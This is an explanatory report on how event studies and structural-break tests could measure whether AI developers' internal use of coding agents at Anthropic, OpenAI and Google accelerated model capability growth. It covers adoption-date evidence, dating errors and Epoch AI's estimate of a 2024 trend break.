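# Event studies of internal coding-agent adoption at AI developers

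## What an event study is and what it would have to show here

An event study is a statistical method for judging whether an event with a known date changed a measured outcome. The analyst tracks the outcome period by period, estimates what it would have been without the event, and compares the two. Financial economists developed the method to study how news moves share prices, and economists who study public policy later adapted it to outcomes that change more slowly. During 2024 and 2025, the companies that develop the leading AI models began using coding agents in their own research and engineering. An event study of this change would test whether their models have improved faster since then.

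### Coding agents, and why anyone wants to date their effect

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Given a bug report, for example, it searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Earlier tools suggested one line at a time or answered questions in a chat window. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer Anthropic about how the company now works, dates the change to 2025. Before then, staff copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. Afterwards, agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files.

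Better coding tools matter to AI research because much of that research involves writing code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding agents help most directly with designing experiments, which includes writing and debugging programs and assembling datasets. AI systems also help with parts of the analysis, such as plotting results and spotting patterns across runs. There is little data so far on how useful they are for monitoring large training runs.

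Dates matter because of a possible feedback loop. If agents speed up the development of the next model, and that model is a better agent, a developer could progress faster and faster. Chan and colleagues treat this as a real possibility with limited evidence, and they note that a shortage of computing power or difficulty fitting agents into real work could weaken the effect. Anthropic is more confident, and its engineers now merge several times as much code as they used to. But code is only an input to progress, and Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure that almost certainly overstates the gain. It also found that human review became a bottleneck once agents wrote more code. Whether the extra code makes models improve faster is a separate question, which outsiders can at least try to answer by testing the models.

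### From share prices to public policy

The standard account of the method in finance is MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997). He traces the method to James Dolley's 1933 paper on stock splits, which may be the first published example. Dolley examined 95 splits from 1921 to 1931 and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26, but he did not adjust for movements in the overall market. Later researchers subtracted those movements and separated out other news that arrived with the event, and by the late 1960s the method had roughly its modern form.

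In that form, the analyst first picks an event window, a short run of days around the event. The analyst then uses a longer stretch before the window to estimate the share's normal return, the return expected if the event had not happened. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. MacKinlay's worked example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index. MacKinlay sorts them into good, bad and no news according to how far earnings departed from analysts' forecasts, then uses a 41-day window around each announcement and estimates the normal return from the 250 trading days before the window.

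Event studies work well in finance for two reasons, and neither applies to coding agents. First, investors react to news at once, so the effect shows up in the price within a day or so, whereas MacKinlay warns that direct measures of productivity may take many months or even years. Second, finance has a great many events and a price for every day, while new frontier models come out every few months. For an abnormal return of one percent across 50 shares, MacKinlay calculates that a test on daily data would detect the effect 94 percent of the time, and a test on monthly data only 12 percent.

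Policy researchers study slower outcomes, so they follow states, firms or hospitals for years around a change in the law. They estimate a separate effect for each period before and after the change, which lets the effect build up or fade. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, also recommends plotting these estimates because the ones from before the event work as a kind of placebo test. They should be near zero, since the event hasn't happened yet. This check is useful, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such tests often lack the power to detect a trend that was already under way, so a flat line before the event doesn't rule one out.

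### One series, one equation

Now take the simplest case, a single series of model scores over time and a single event. Epidemiologists call this an interrupted time series. The basic equation is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t0) + error

Here y(t) is the score at time t, a is the level of the series at t = 0, and b is the slope before the event, in points per year. The effect should begin to show at date t0. The term max(0, t − t0) is zero up to t0 and equals the time elapsed since t0 after that, so c is the change in slope and b + c is the slope after the event. The error term covers everything else that moves individual models' scores off the line.

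Suppose a series gains 10 points a year before the event and c is 5. It then gains 15 points a year after the event, so the slope ratio (the rate after the break divided by the rate before) is 1.5. The series is only 2.5 points above its old trend six months after t0, 5 points above it after a year, and 10 points above it after two years.

That is a trend break, a lasting change of slope. In a jump, the level shifts once and the old slope resumes. To allow for a jump, the analyst adds a term that equals zero before t0 and a constant d afterwards. If d is 5 and the slope doesn't change, the series moves 5 points above the old line immediately and is still 5 points above it two years later. At the one-year mark alone, this jump looks the same as the trend break above, so the analyst needs to check how the gap changes over time as well as its size.

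Whether to expect an immediate jump or a change of slope depends on how the event works. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, say the analyst must decide this before looking at the outcome. Choosing the shape that fits best makes the analyst more likely to mistake random variation for an effect. Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risk from secondhand smoke fades quickly once exposure stops, so the model allowed for an immediate jump and no change of slope. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by about 11 percent.

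Better tools for researchers should have a different effect. Moving a company's engineers over to agents doesn't immediately change its best model. If the agents speed up research, the staff get more done each week, and more improvement goes into the next model and the ones after it. Capability then grows faster, so the effect is a change in slope.

The effect of adoption could look different from a simple change of slope in several ways. Agents might clear a backlog of improvements that nobody had found time for, which would give a one-off gain, closer to a jump. Anthropic does report that its staff use Claude for long-deferred clean-up work. Models are also released at intervals, so half a year of faster work can look like a small jump at the next release, and it takes several releases to see that the slope has changed. If the feedback loop is real and strong, the slope should keep rising,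 producing a curve instead of a kink. A change of slope is therefore the first thing to look for, and the equation approximates whatever follows.

### What goes on the left-hand side

Three measures of the outcome, y, recur in this report. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the approach, lists among its uses detecting a rapid acceleration of the kind that automated AI research might cause.

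ECI's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the absolute slope of a trend on this scale is therefore meaningless, but a relative change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. This suits an event study well, since the slope ratio measures relative change.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which it used to calculate a slope ratio for its own models. Anthropic (2026) reported the AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document covering the model's abilities and safety tests. The AECI uses Epoch's method but, as a statistical consultant explains in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, also draws on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Scores on the two indices are therefore not directly comparable, and outsiders cannot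 rerun the internal tests.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about twelve hours two years later. When ECI launched, a 5-point gain in ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

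Because the time horizon grows by doubling, its curve in minutes keeps getting steeper, and the equation above would return a positive c at almost any t0. On a log scale, steady doubling is a straight line, so a break means that the doubling has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm for this reason. Sun and Shapiro warn more generally in *Linear Panel Event Studies* that the assumptions behind an event study depend on the scale of the outcome. This also applies to ECI, whose equal steps come from a statistical model, so a straight line on ECI is partly a result of how Epoch built the index.

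### Cruder and better comparisons

A simple before-and-after comparison subtracts the average score before the event from the average after it and attributes the difference to the event. This doesn't work when scores would have risen anyway. Models released in 2026 are better than models released in 2024, and they would have been better even if no engineer had used a coding agent. The equation avoids this mistake by comparing the later scores with a continuation of the earlier trend.

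The stronger alternative is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design of its kind. It needs comparison units, meaning units that the event did not touch:

effect = (change among the treated) − (change among the untreated)

Roth and colleagues illustrate the method with American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and states that did not. If insurance coverage rose by 5 points in the first group and by 2 in the second, the estimated effect would be 3 points. The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the expansion, coverage would on average have changed by the same amount in both groups, though they need not start from the same level. The method's great advantage is that anything that affects both groups equally,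 such as a recession, cancels out.

An untreated group for coding agents would have to consist of frontier developers that kept building models without agents while their rivals adopted them, and it is hard to name one such developer. In principle, a study could do without this group. Miller's online appendix to the guide lists designs in which every unit eventually adopts and the comparison comes only from differences in timing. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume many units. The method also assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect the others' outcomes, whereas AI developers sell their agents to the public and learn from each other's models.

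The remaining option is a single series, which uses each developer's own past, or the industry's, in place of a comparison group. This is the weakest event-study design because a shock that reaches every developer at once no longer cancels out and is included in c.

### The five premises

To get from "progress sped up" to "coding agents sped it up", the argument needs all of the following.

1. Adoption has a date. It need not be a single day. Lopez Bernal and colleagues allow for a gradual roll-out so long as the period is well defined. If there is no such period, the analyst has no t0 and can slide the event along the calendar until it meets a break. Finance has been here before: MacKinlay reports that event studies of new regulations have often disappointed, because politicians debate a rule for months or years and investors adjust a little at a time.

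2. An output series breaks. The estimate of c has to be positive by more than chance would produce. If no series breaks, there is nothing for agents to explain. Failure to find a break proves less than that, however, since a modest change of slope can hide for a long time in a series with few models and a good deal of scatter. The Italian study had 59 months of data with at least 600 admissions in each.

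3. The break comes after the right delay. Researchers who work faster in March do not have a better model on sale in March. The lead time between a change in how research is done and its appearance in a finished model separates the date of adoption from t0, and if the break comes too soon for that, something else caused it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues preferred heart attacks to lung cancer as an outcome for the smoking ban on just these grounds, because the lag for cancer is long and highly variable. The delay also has to be fixed in advance. An analyst who will accept anything from no delay to two years can match almost any break to almost any adoption.

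4. Nothing else changed then. If another cause of faster progress arrived at about the same time, a simultaneous shock, then c measures the two together and the equation cannot divide them. This is a practical worry. Epoch AI did find an acceleration in public measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and several changes in training and computing arrived within the same few months.

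5. Nobody reacted beforehand. Read literally, this is trivial, since causes come before their effects. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, explain that researchers mean something else by it: that knowledge of the plan did not already change behaviour. A developer that expects good agents next year might put off tedious engineering until they come, or reorganise its code early so that agents can work on it. If so, b no longer describes the normal pace. Work put off makes the earlier slope too shallow and exaggerates c; early preparation that pays off at once makes the slope too steep and shrinks it. Nor will the data reveal which premise has failed. Sun and Shapiro caution that an analyst cannot separate anticipation from a trend that was going to diverge anyway, so a bend that begins shortly before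 t0 could come from people getting ready for agents or from a line that was never straight.

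## When AI developers began using coding agents

The first premise requires a date, and "when the company adopted coding agents" can mean at least four moments: when someone builds a working prototype, when many of the engineers get access and start using it, when the company releases the tool to the public, or when agents come to do more than half of the work, on some measure of work. Public launches have the most exact dates, but they are the least useful of the four because staff usually have the tool first. The shift to agents doing a large part of the work probably matters most for research speed, but its date is vague at every developer.

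### Anthropic

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as a side project. *How Claude Code is built* (Gergely, 2025), which draws on interviews with the people who made the tool, reports that the engineer Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and began building prototypes on the Claude 3.6 model. One ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Colleagues got a usable version in November 2024. About 20 percent of the Engineering team used it on the first day, and 50 percent were using it by the fifth.

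Cherny gives much the same account in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview. The core team got the tool first, then all engineers and researchers, and the chart of daily internal users was "vertical" for days. Nobody seems to have ordered staff to use it. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalls that chief executive Dario Amodei asked, "are you forcing engineers to use this?"

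Claude Code's prototype does not mark exactly when Anthropic's staff began using coding agents. Cherny names an earlier internal research project, Clide, as Claude Code's predecessor in a transcript that the blog hoctroviet reposted. He also told Latent Space that Anthropic's staff use rival coding tools. Some staff may therefore have worked with agents before September 2024, though probably not many.

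AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* dates the first release to 24 February 2025 and general availability to 22 May 2025. If the correct event date is November 2024, an outsider who uses the first release would date the event three months late, and one who uses general availability would date it six months late.

But November 2024 may not be the right event, because the agent wrote very little of the company's code for about the first three months. Anthropic puts Claude's share of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) in the low single digits before the February 2025 release. By May 2026 the share was over 80 percent. A straight line between those two figures reaches 50 percent in late November 2025, a year after half the engineers had started using the tool. The real path was surely not straight, so the share could have reached 50 percent some months earlier or later.

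The 80 percent covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. This figure is conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no human typed. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The difference matters for an event study because much AI research consists of scripts and experiments. One employee told the company's interviewers in 2025 that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". Agents may have taken over research code earlier than production code, in which case the production share gives too late a date for research.

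Anthropic also counts the lines of code merged per engineer per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same essay gives the multiple of 8 relative to the whole period from 2021 to 2025. The two baselines should give slightly different multiples because output had already risen in 2025, which also makes 2024 the cleaner baseline. An analyst could use either the 2025 or the 2026 change in slope as the event date. The essay's phases don't give a more precise date, since the coding-agent phase runs from 2025 to 2026 and the phase labeled "today" covers autonomous agents that hand hours of work to other agents.

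Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025. They said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. The earlier figure relies on respondents' memory and describes a time before Claude Code existed, so it must be mostly chat. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work. The company also reports that merged pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) per engineer rose 67 percent when Engineering adopted Claude Code. It gives no date for that comparison, and Gergely notes that the engineering headcount doubled around the same time.

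Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Part of the rise from 80 to 90 percent could come from the definition, because "contributions" may not cover the same lines as the earlier production figure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. An analyst using only this measure would date the start of adoption to the spring of 2026.

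### OpenAI

OpenAI first released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025 as a limited command-line version, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data by OpenAI staff and academics. By July, half of OpenAI's technical staff were using it, according to the investor Tunguz. In October, OpenAI said that 92 percent of its technical staff used Codex daily and completed 70 percent more pull requests a week, VentureBeat reported from the company's developer conference. In December, OpenAI gave nearly the same figures on its forum and added that Codex reviewed every internal pull request. The Next Web reported that use across the whole workforce, including lawyers and recruiters, rose from roughly 40 percent in August 2025 to nearly 98 percent by mid-2026.

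By those numbers, OpenAI adopted agents in the second half of 2025, but measures of how much people used them give later dates. Johnston and colleagues calculate Codex's share of all the text that staff generate in Codex or ChatGPT, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). By January 2026, Codex accounted for more than half of engineers' AI use, and by March its share for the average engineer had passed 90 percent. Half the technical staff were using Codex in July 2025, about six months before the earliest published evidence that it accounted for half of engineers' AI use.

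The token share measures a switch from one OpenAI product to another, not how much code people still type by hand. The two products also overlap. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60 percent of turns in Codex and 22 percent of turns in ChatGPT called an outside tool, such as a program that runs code.

Researchers seem to have started using coding agents even later than product engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Until June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday.

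The 92 percent from October 2025 and the modest use at the start of 2026 can both be true, because "daily use" counts someone who asks Codex for one small fix a day the same as someone who keeps five agents running. Johnston and colleagues found that in June 2026, 29 percent of the users on OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in a week, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens as in November 2025. For explaining faster model progress, researchers' heavy use is closer to the cause than the share of staff who open the tool, which suggests dating adoption to 2026.

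Runtime and spending are also imperfect measures, because an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, and people still steer the agents. OpenAI found that someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases where Codex succeeded at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

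### Google and Meta

Google has published the longest run of figures, but they are the hardest to use. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported in June 2024 that AI autocomplete supplied 50 percent of code characters. In October 2024 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code (McKenna, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, 2024). His figure was around 30 percent in 2025 (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). It reached 50 percent that autumn and 75 percent in April 2026 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026).

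Read as one series, Google's AI share halved during the summer of 2024 and then tripled. Almost certainly nothing of the kind happened. The 50 percent from June 2024 leaves pasted text out of the total, and engineers paste a great deal. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give the share both ways for the same tool in the same four weeks of March 2025:

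share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

The AI's share of characters is 28.7 percent if the denominator includes pasted text and 70.6 percent if it doesn't. These figures imply that for every 71 characters from the AI, engineers typed about 29 and pasted about 146. Pichai's figures of "more than a quarter" and "around 30 percent" closely resemble the share that includes pasted text, though none of the reports gives a definition.

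A bigger problem for this purpose is that most of the series doesn't measure coding agents. Autocomplete belongs to an earlier generation of tools, but by April 2026 Pichai was calling the workflow "truly agentic", so the meaning of the headline percentage had changed at some point. Computer Weekly reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the February 2026 earnings call that coding agents wrote about 50 percent of the company's code. That equals Pichai's figure from the previous autumn for AI-generated code of every kind. Either agents had already replaced autocomplete almost entirely or, as seems more likely, Ashkenazi was using the word "agents" loosely. Tabachnyk and colleagues, who build these tools, describe AI that completes whole tasks under supervision as the next milestone, and note that such products had not been used in the company long enough to study in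 the same depth. Several of their references have access dates from August 2025, so they were probably describing the middle of that year.

Company-wide figures also cover engineers on Search, Chrome and advertising, so they include far more people than those who build Google's models. Some teams at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, have had permission to use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Pichai's percentages don't show when those teams changed how they work.

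The available reports on Meta give targets but don't show when use began, so the comparison excludes Meta. In April 2026 Semafor reported that the company was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year, and TechSpot describes formal AI usage targets for Meta's engineering teams.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal prototype | September 2024, to the month; Gergely | Undated | Undated for agents |
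| Wide internal use | November 2024, half of Engineering within five days; Gergely | July 2025, half of technical staff; Tunguz | June 2024 for autocomplete; Chandra and Tabachnyk. Undated for agents |
| Public launch | 24 February 2025, general release 22 May 2025; AI Agent Index | April 2025, to the month; Johnston and colleagues | No single product |
| Majority use | Between February 2025 and May 2026, share of merged code; Anthropic | By January 2026, share of engineers' AI tokens; Johnston and colleagues | Autumn 2025, share of new code from AI of any kind; Semafor |

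### Why better records would not give one date

The adoption dates are vague partly because of gaps in what the companies have published, and partly because adoption happened person by person and team by team, so even a complete internal log would not give a single date. Google has such a log for one tool, Transform Code, which makes small edits on request. Tabachnyk and colleagues identified about 36,000 developers who first used it at various times between January and December 2024, and another 18,000 who had not used it by the end of the year. Agents also spread unevenly. Claude Code's makers told Latent Space soon after the public launch that the tool had written about 80 percent of its own code, well before Anthropic as a whole reached that share. At OpenAI, engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex by January 2026, when legal and recruiting staff had barely started using it.

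Claude Code also changed substantially while people were adopting it. It ran on Claude 3.6 as a prototype, on the Claude 4 models at the time of the August 2025 survey, and on Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic found that the tool took about 10 actions before needing human input in early 2025, and about 20 six months later. Anthropic also reports that the tool's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Better models also drew in more users, so adoption is partly a result of the progress that event studies use it to explain.

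Staff get these improvements before the public does. Willison notes that Claude Code's developers give new features to Anthropic employees first and release only those that employees keep using. Anthropic's staff also had access to Mythos Preview before its release. Public release dates therefore trail internal use with each improvement, and outsiders can't assume the gap is constant.

The companies also choose which numbers to publish, and when. Most of these figures come from a product conference, an earnings call, a securities filing or a company essay. The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Companies have little reason to announce a low share, so the low early values mostly appear later, for comparison with a much higher one. Anthropic published its "low single digits" for early 2025 only in 2026, next to the 80 percent. Companies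 also don't report the same measures each time. Three months after giving the 75 percent figure, Google's chief executive gave no code share in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). He instead described a Chrome team that expected to finish a two-year project in three months with the help of Google's agent platform, Antigravity, an anecdote that can't be added to a time series.

### What a wrong date costs

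Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points a year before agents take effect and 30 points a year afterwards, so the true slope ratio is 2. An analyst compares the average rate of gain in the 18 months before the event date with the average in the 18 months after it.

If the chosen date is six months late, the earlier window contains twelve months at the old rate of 15 points a year and six months at the new rate of 30. The models gain 15 + 15 = 30 points in that year and a half, or 20 points a year. The later window is all at the new rate, so the measured ratio is 30/20 = 1.5 instead of the true 30/15 = 2.

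If the adoption date used is six months too early, the earlier window still gives the correct rate of 15 points a year. The later window has six months at the old rate and twelve at the new one, for a gain of 7.5 + 30 = 37.5 points, or 25 points a year. The measured ratio is 25/15 = 1.67.

For a true ratio r, a window of w months on each side and an error of e months (no longer than the window), the results are

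date too late: measured ratio = r / (1 + (r − 1)·e/w)

date too early: measured ratio = r − (r − 1)·e/w

Dating adoption too late or too early pulls the measured ratio towards 1, and a late date lowers it more than an equally early one. With a twelve-month error, a true ratio of 2 shrinks to 1.2 if the date is late and 1.33 if it is early. With an 18-month error in either direction, the change disappears. For six-month errors, fitting a straight line to each window, with models spread evenly over time, lowers the ratio slightly less than comparing averages does, giving 1.59 for a late date and 1.74 for an early one.

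Errors of this size are realistic. At Anthropic, half of Engineering was using the tool about a year before Claude plausibly wrote half of the merged code. If wide use is what matters, the public release in February 2025 is three months too late as an event date, and the analyst would estimate a true ratio of 2 as 1.71. If what matters is Claude writing most of the merged code, and the straight-line guess of November 2025 is about right, the same date is nine months too early and the estimate would be 1.5. The analyst can't correct for the error without knowing its direction, which depends on which kind of adoption speeds up research.

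An error in the adoption date is more likely to hide a small effect than a large one. If the true ratio is 1.3 and the date used is a year late, the measured ratio is 1.08, which is hard to distinguish from no change when a developer releases only a few frontier models a year. A study that finds no effect could therefore mean that agents made no difference or that the analyst used the wrong date.

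Gradual adoption lowers the measured acceleration even when the event date is as good as it can be. Suppose the rate of progress climbs steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over twelve months, and the event date falls exactly in the middle. The earlier window then averages 16.25 points a year and the later one 28.75, which gives a ratio of 1.77 instead of 2. Leaving the transition year out of both windows would restore the ratio of 2, but the analyst would need to know when the transition began and ended.

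All of these calculations ignore the lead time. Adding it moves every date later but doesn't remove the error, because if the adoption date is six months off, the date when the effect should appear is also six months off. Trying many dates and keeping the one with the highest ratio would find the true date in this noiseless example, since every error lowers the ratio. But this method is not reliable with real scores, which are noisy.

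### A dose in place of a date

An analyst can avoid choosing a date by using the dose, meaning how intensively a developer uses agents at each point in time. Let D(t) be the dose at time t, on a scale from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use), and let L be the lead time. The rate of progress at time t is then

rate(t) = b + k·D(t − L)

Here b is the rate without agents and k is the extra rate at full dose. The analyst adds these rates up over time to get the score. If b and k are both 15 points a year, a dose of 0.4 gives 21 points a year once the lead time has passed, and a dose of 0.8 gives 27. If a company moved from no use to full use overnight, the equation would be the same as the earlier one with a single break, and k would equal c, the change in slope.

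This version can account for slow adoption. It also makes more detailed predictions than the dated version. Progress should speed up while the dose is rising and continue at a steady rate when the dose levels off, and two developers that adopted at different speeds should show different curves. However, this version requires a time series of the dose rather than a single date, and it relies on several assumptions about that series.

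One doubtful assumption is that equal steps in the dose have equal effects, so that going from 0 to 10 percent of code matters as much as going from 80 to 90. Agents may do the easy chores first. Staff told Anthropic in 2025 that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, and some of that was optional, such as interactive dashboards. Such work raises the amount of agent-written code but may do little for the next model. The analyst can fit a curve instead of a straight line, but a curve requires more data, and there are few frontier models to estimate it from.

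The unit of measurement also has to mean the same thing throughout the series. Google's percentages don't, since the early ones cover autocomplete and the later ones cover agents. Anthropic's share of code written by Claude is more consistent because it comes from one company and apparently one method, but a line that Claude wrote in early 2025 needed much closer supervision than one it wrote in 2026.

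Choosing the right dose is harder still, because the published figures conflict. Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. If that share is the dose, most of the possible acceleration was already under way, subject to the lead time, and little more could come, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. If the dose is instead the share of research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, the acceleration had hardly begun. OpenAI's data have the same conflict. Nearly all of its technical staff used agents daily by October 2025, but agent runtime overtook human working hours only in mid-2026. An analyst who can choose among these measures after seeing the model scores has as much freedom to find a match as one who can adjust the date. Of the published measures, researchers' agent use relative to their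 own working hours seems the most relevant, but OpenAI has reported its trend only for 2026.

Finally, the design requires that nothing else that speeds up progress rises in step with the dose, and that the dose isn't itself a product of better models. A smooth, rising series is poor for checking this because many other series in the industry also rise smoothly. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose along with Codex adoption and reached a record in August 2026, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. An abrupt event at least changes the trend at a particular time. A dose series is most informative where it has sudden jumps or pauses that computing power did not share. Johnston and colleagues found such a jump in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, where Codex's share of tokens rose from roughly 20 to 75 percent within a month in the spring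 of 2026, during a company push with training sessions. Lawyers and recruiters don't train models, but a similar jump in a research team would be far more useful than a company-wide percentage.

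## Breaks found in public capability trends

The second premise requires a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which outsiders can look for in public test scores. Epoch AI has found such a rise and dated it to 2024. Hardly anyone was using coding agents then, so it matters how certain that date is.

### Testing a date and searching for one

The standard tool for a date chosen in advance is the Chow test. As Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, explains, the analyst fits the series twice, once with the same coefficients throughout and once with coefficients that may change at the chosen date. The test asks whether the second fit is better by more than chance would produce:

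F = [(S0 − S1) / k] / [S1 / (n − m)]

S0 is the sum of squared errors for the model without a break, and S1 is the sum for the model with one. The number of observations is n, the number of coefficients that may change is k, and the total number of coefficients in the model with the break is m. Suppose 24 model scores give S0 = 100 and S1 = 80 when only the slope may change, with k = 1 and m = 3. Then F = ((100 − 80)/1) / (80/(24 − 3)) = 5.25. F would exceed 4.3 in only 5 percent of series without a break, so the test finds a break in this series at the usual 5 percent level.

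An analyst with no date in mind who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest F is more likely to find a false break, because some dates in any noisy series look like breaks by chance. With 20 independent dates and a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower but still far above 5 percent.

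The economist Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large the biggest F tends to be when there is no break, and published tables of critical values for it. For one changing coefficient in a large sample, the 5 percent critical value rises from 3.8 to about 8.7, so the 5.25 in the example would no longer be significant.

Even these higher thresholds can be too low when data are scarce. Hansen searched quarterly figures for US GDP from 1960 to 2011, about 200 observations, for a change in seven coefficients. The largest test statistic was 27, just above Andrews's 1 percent threshold of 26.72. Hansen then ran the same search on many simulated series with no break. Almost 11 percent of them produced a statistic at least that large, so the apparent break was no longer significant. Series of frontier AI models have a tenth as many observations.

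### How uncertain a break date can be

It is easier to detect a break in a series than to date it. In the GDP example, the best estimate of the break date was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90 percent interval from spring 1979 to spring 1982. Another method, which Hansen recommends as a check, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate.

Casini and Perron (2018) explain the disagreement in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. When the break is small, the narrow kind of confidence interval contains the true date less often than its stated confidence level. The wide kind has the most accurate coverage, but it can span the whole sample, in which case it barely narrows down the date.

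The estimated date also depends on how many breaks the analyst allows. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, used US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing to illustrate methods for dating breaks. *US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package strucchange, reruns the dating on Hansen's 54 years of monthly data. A single break falls in December 1981, but if the analyst allows two, they fall in July 1965 and April 1991 instead. The model with no breaks scores best, by a very small margin, on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

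*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) supplied the theory for deciding how many breaks a series has. The number matters here because AI progress could have sped up once in 2024 for one reason and again later because of agents. In many models, fitting one break to a series with two will still find one of them, given enough data. Casini and Perron report that this is not true for breaks in a linear trend, the kind at issue here. A single break fitted to a long run of capability scores could therefore fall at a date when nothing changed.

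### Epoch AI's first estimate

In its first analysis, Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and kept only the 17 that set a new record on release. It then fitted two straight segments that had to meet at a breakpoint, using the equation from the first section of this report but with the breakpoint, t0, unknown. Epoch tried 5,000 values for t0, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and kept the one with the smallest total squared error.

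The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch resampled the data and repeated the fit to estimate how much these results depend on the sample of models. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date.

The broken line had a better BIC than an unbroken one in about 80 percent of Epoch's resampled datasets. It had a better Akaike information criterion (AIC), a similar score with a lighter penalty for extra parameters here, in 90 percent. Neither penalty fully accounts for the search for a break date, because both treat the date as one more ordinary parameter.

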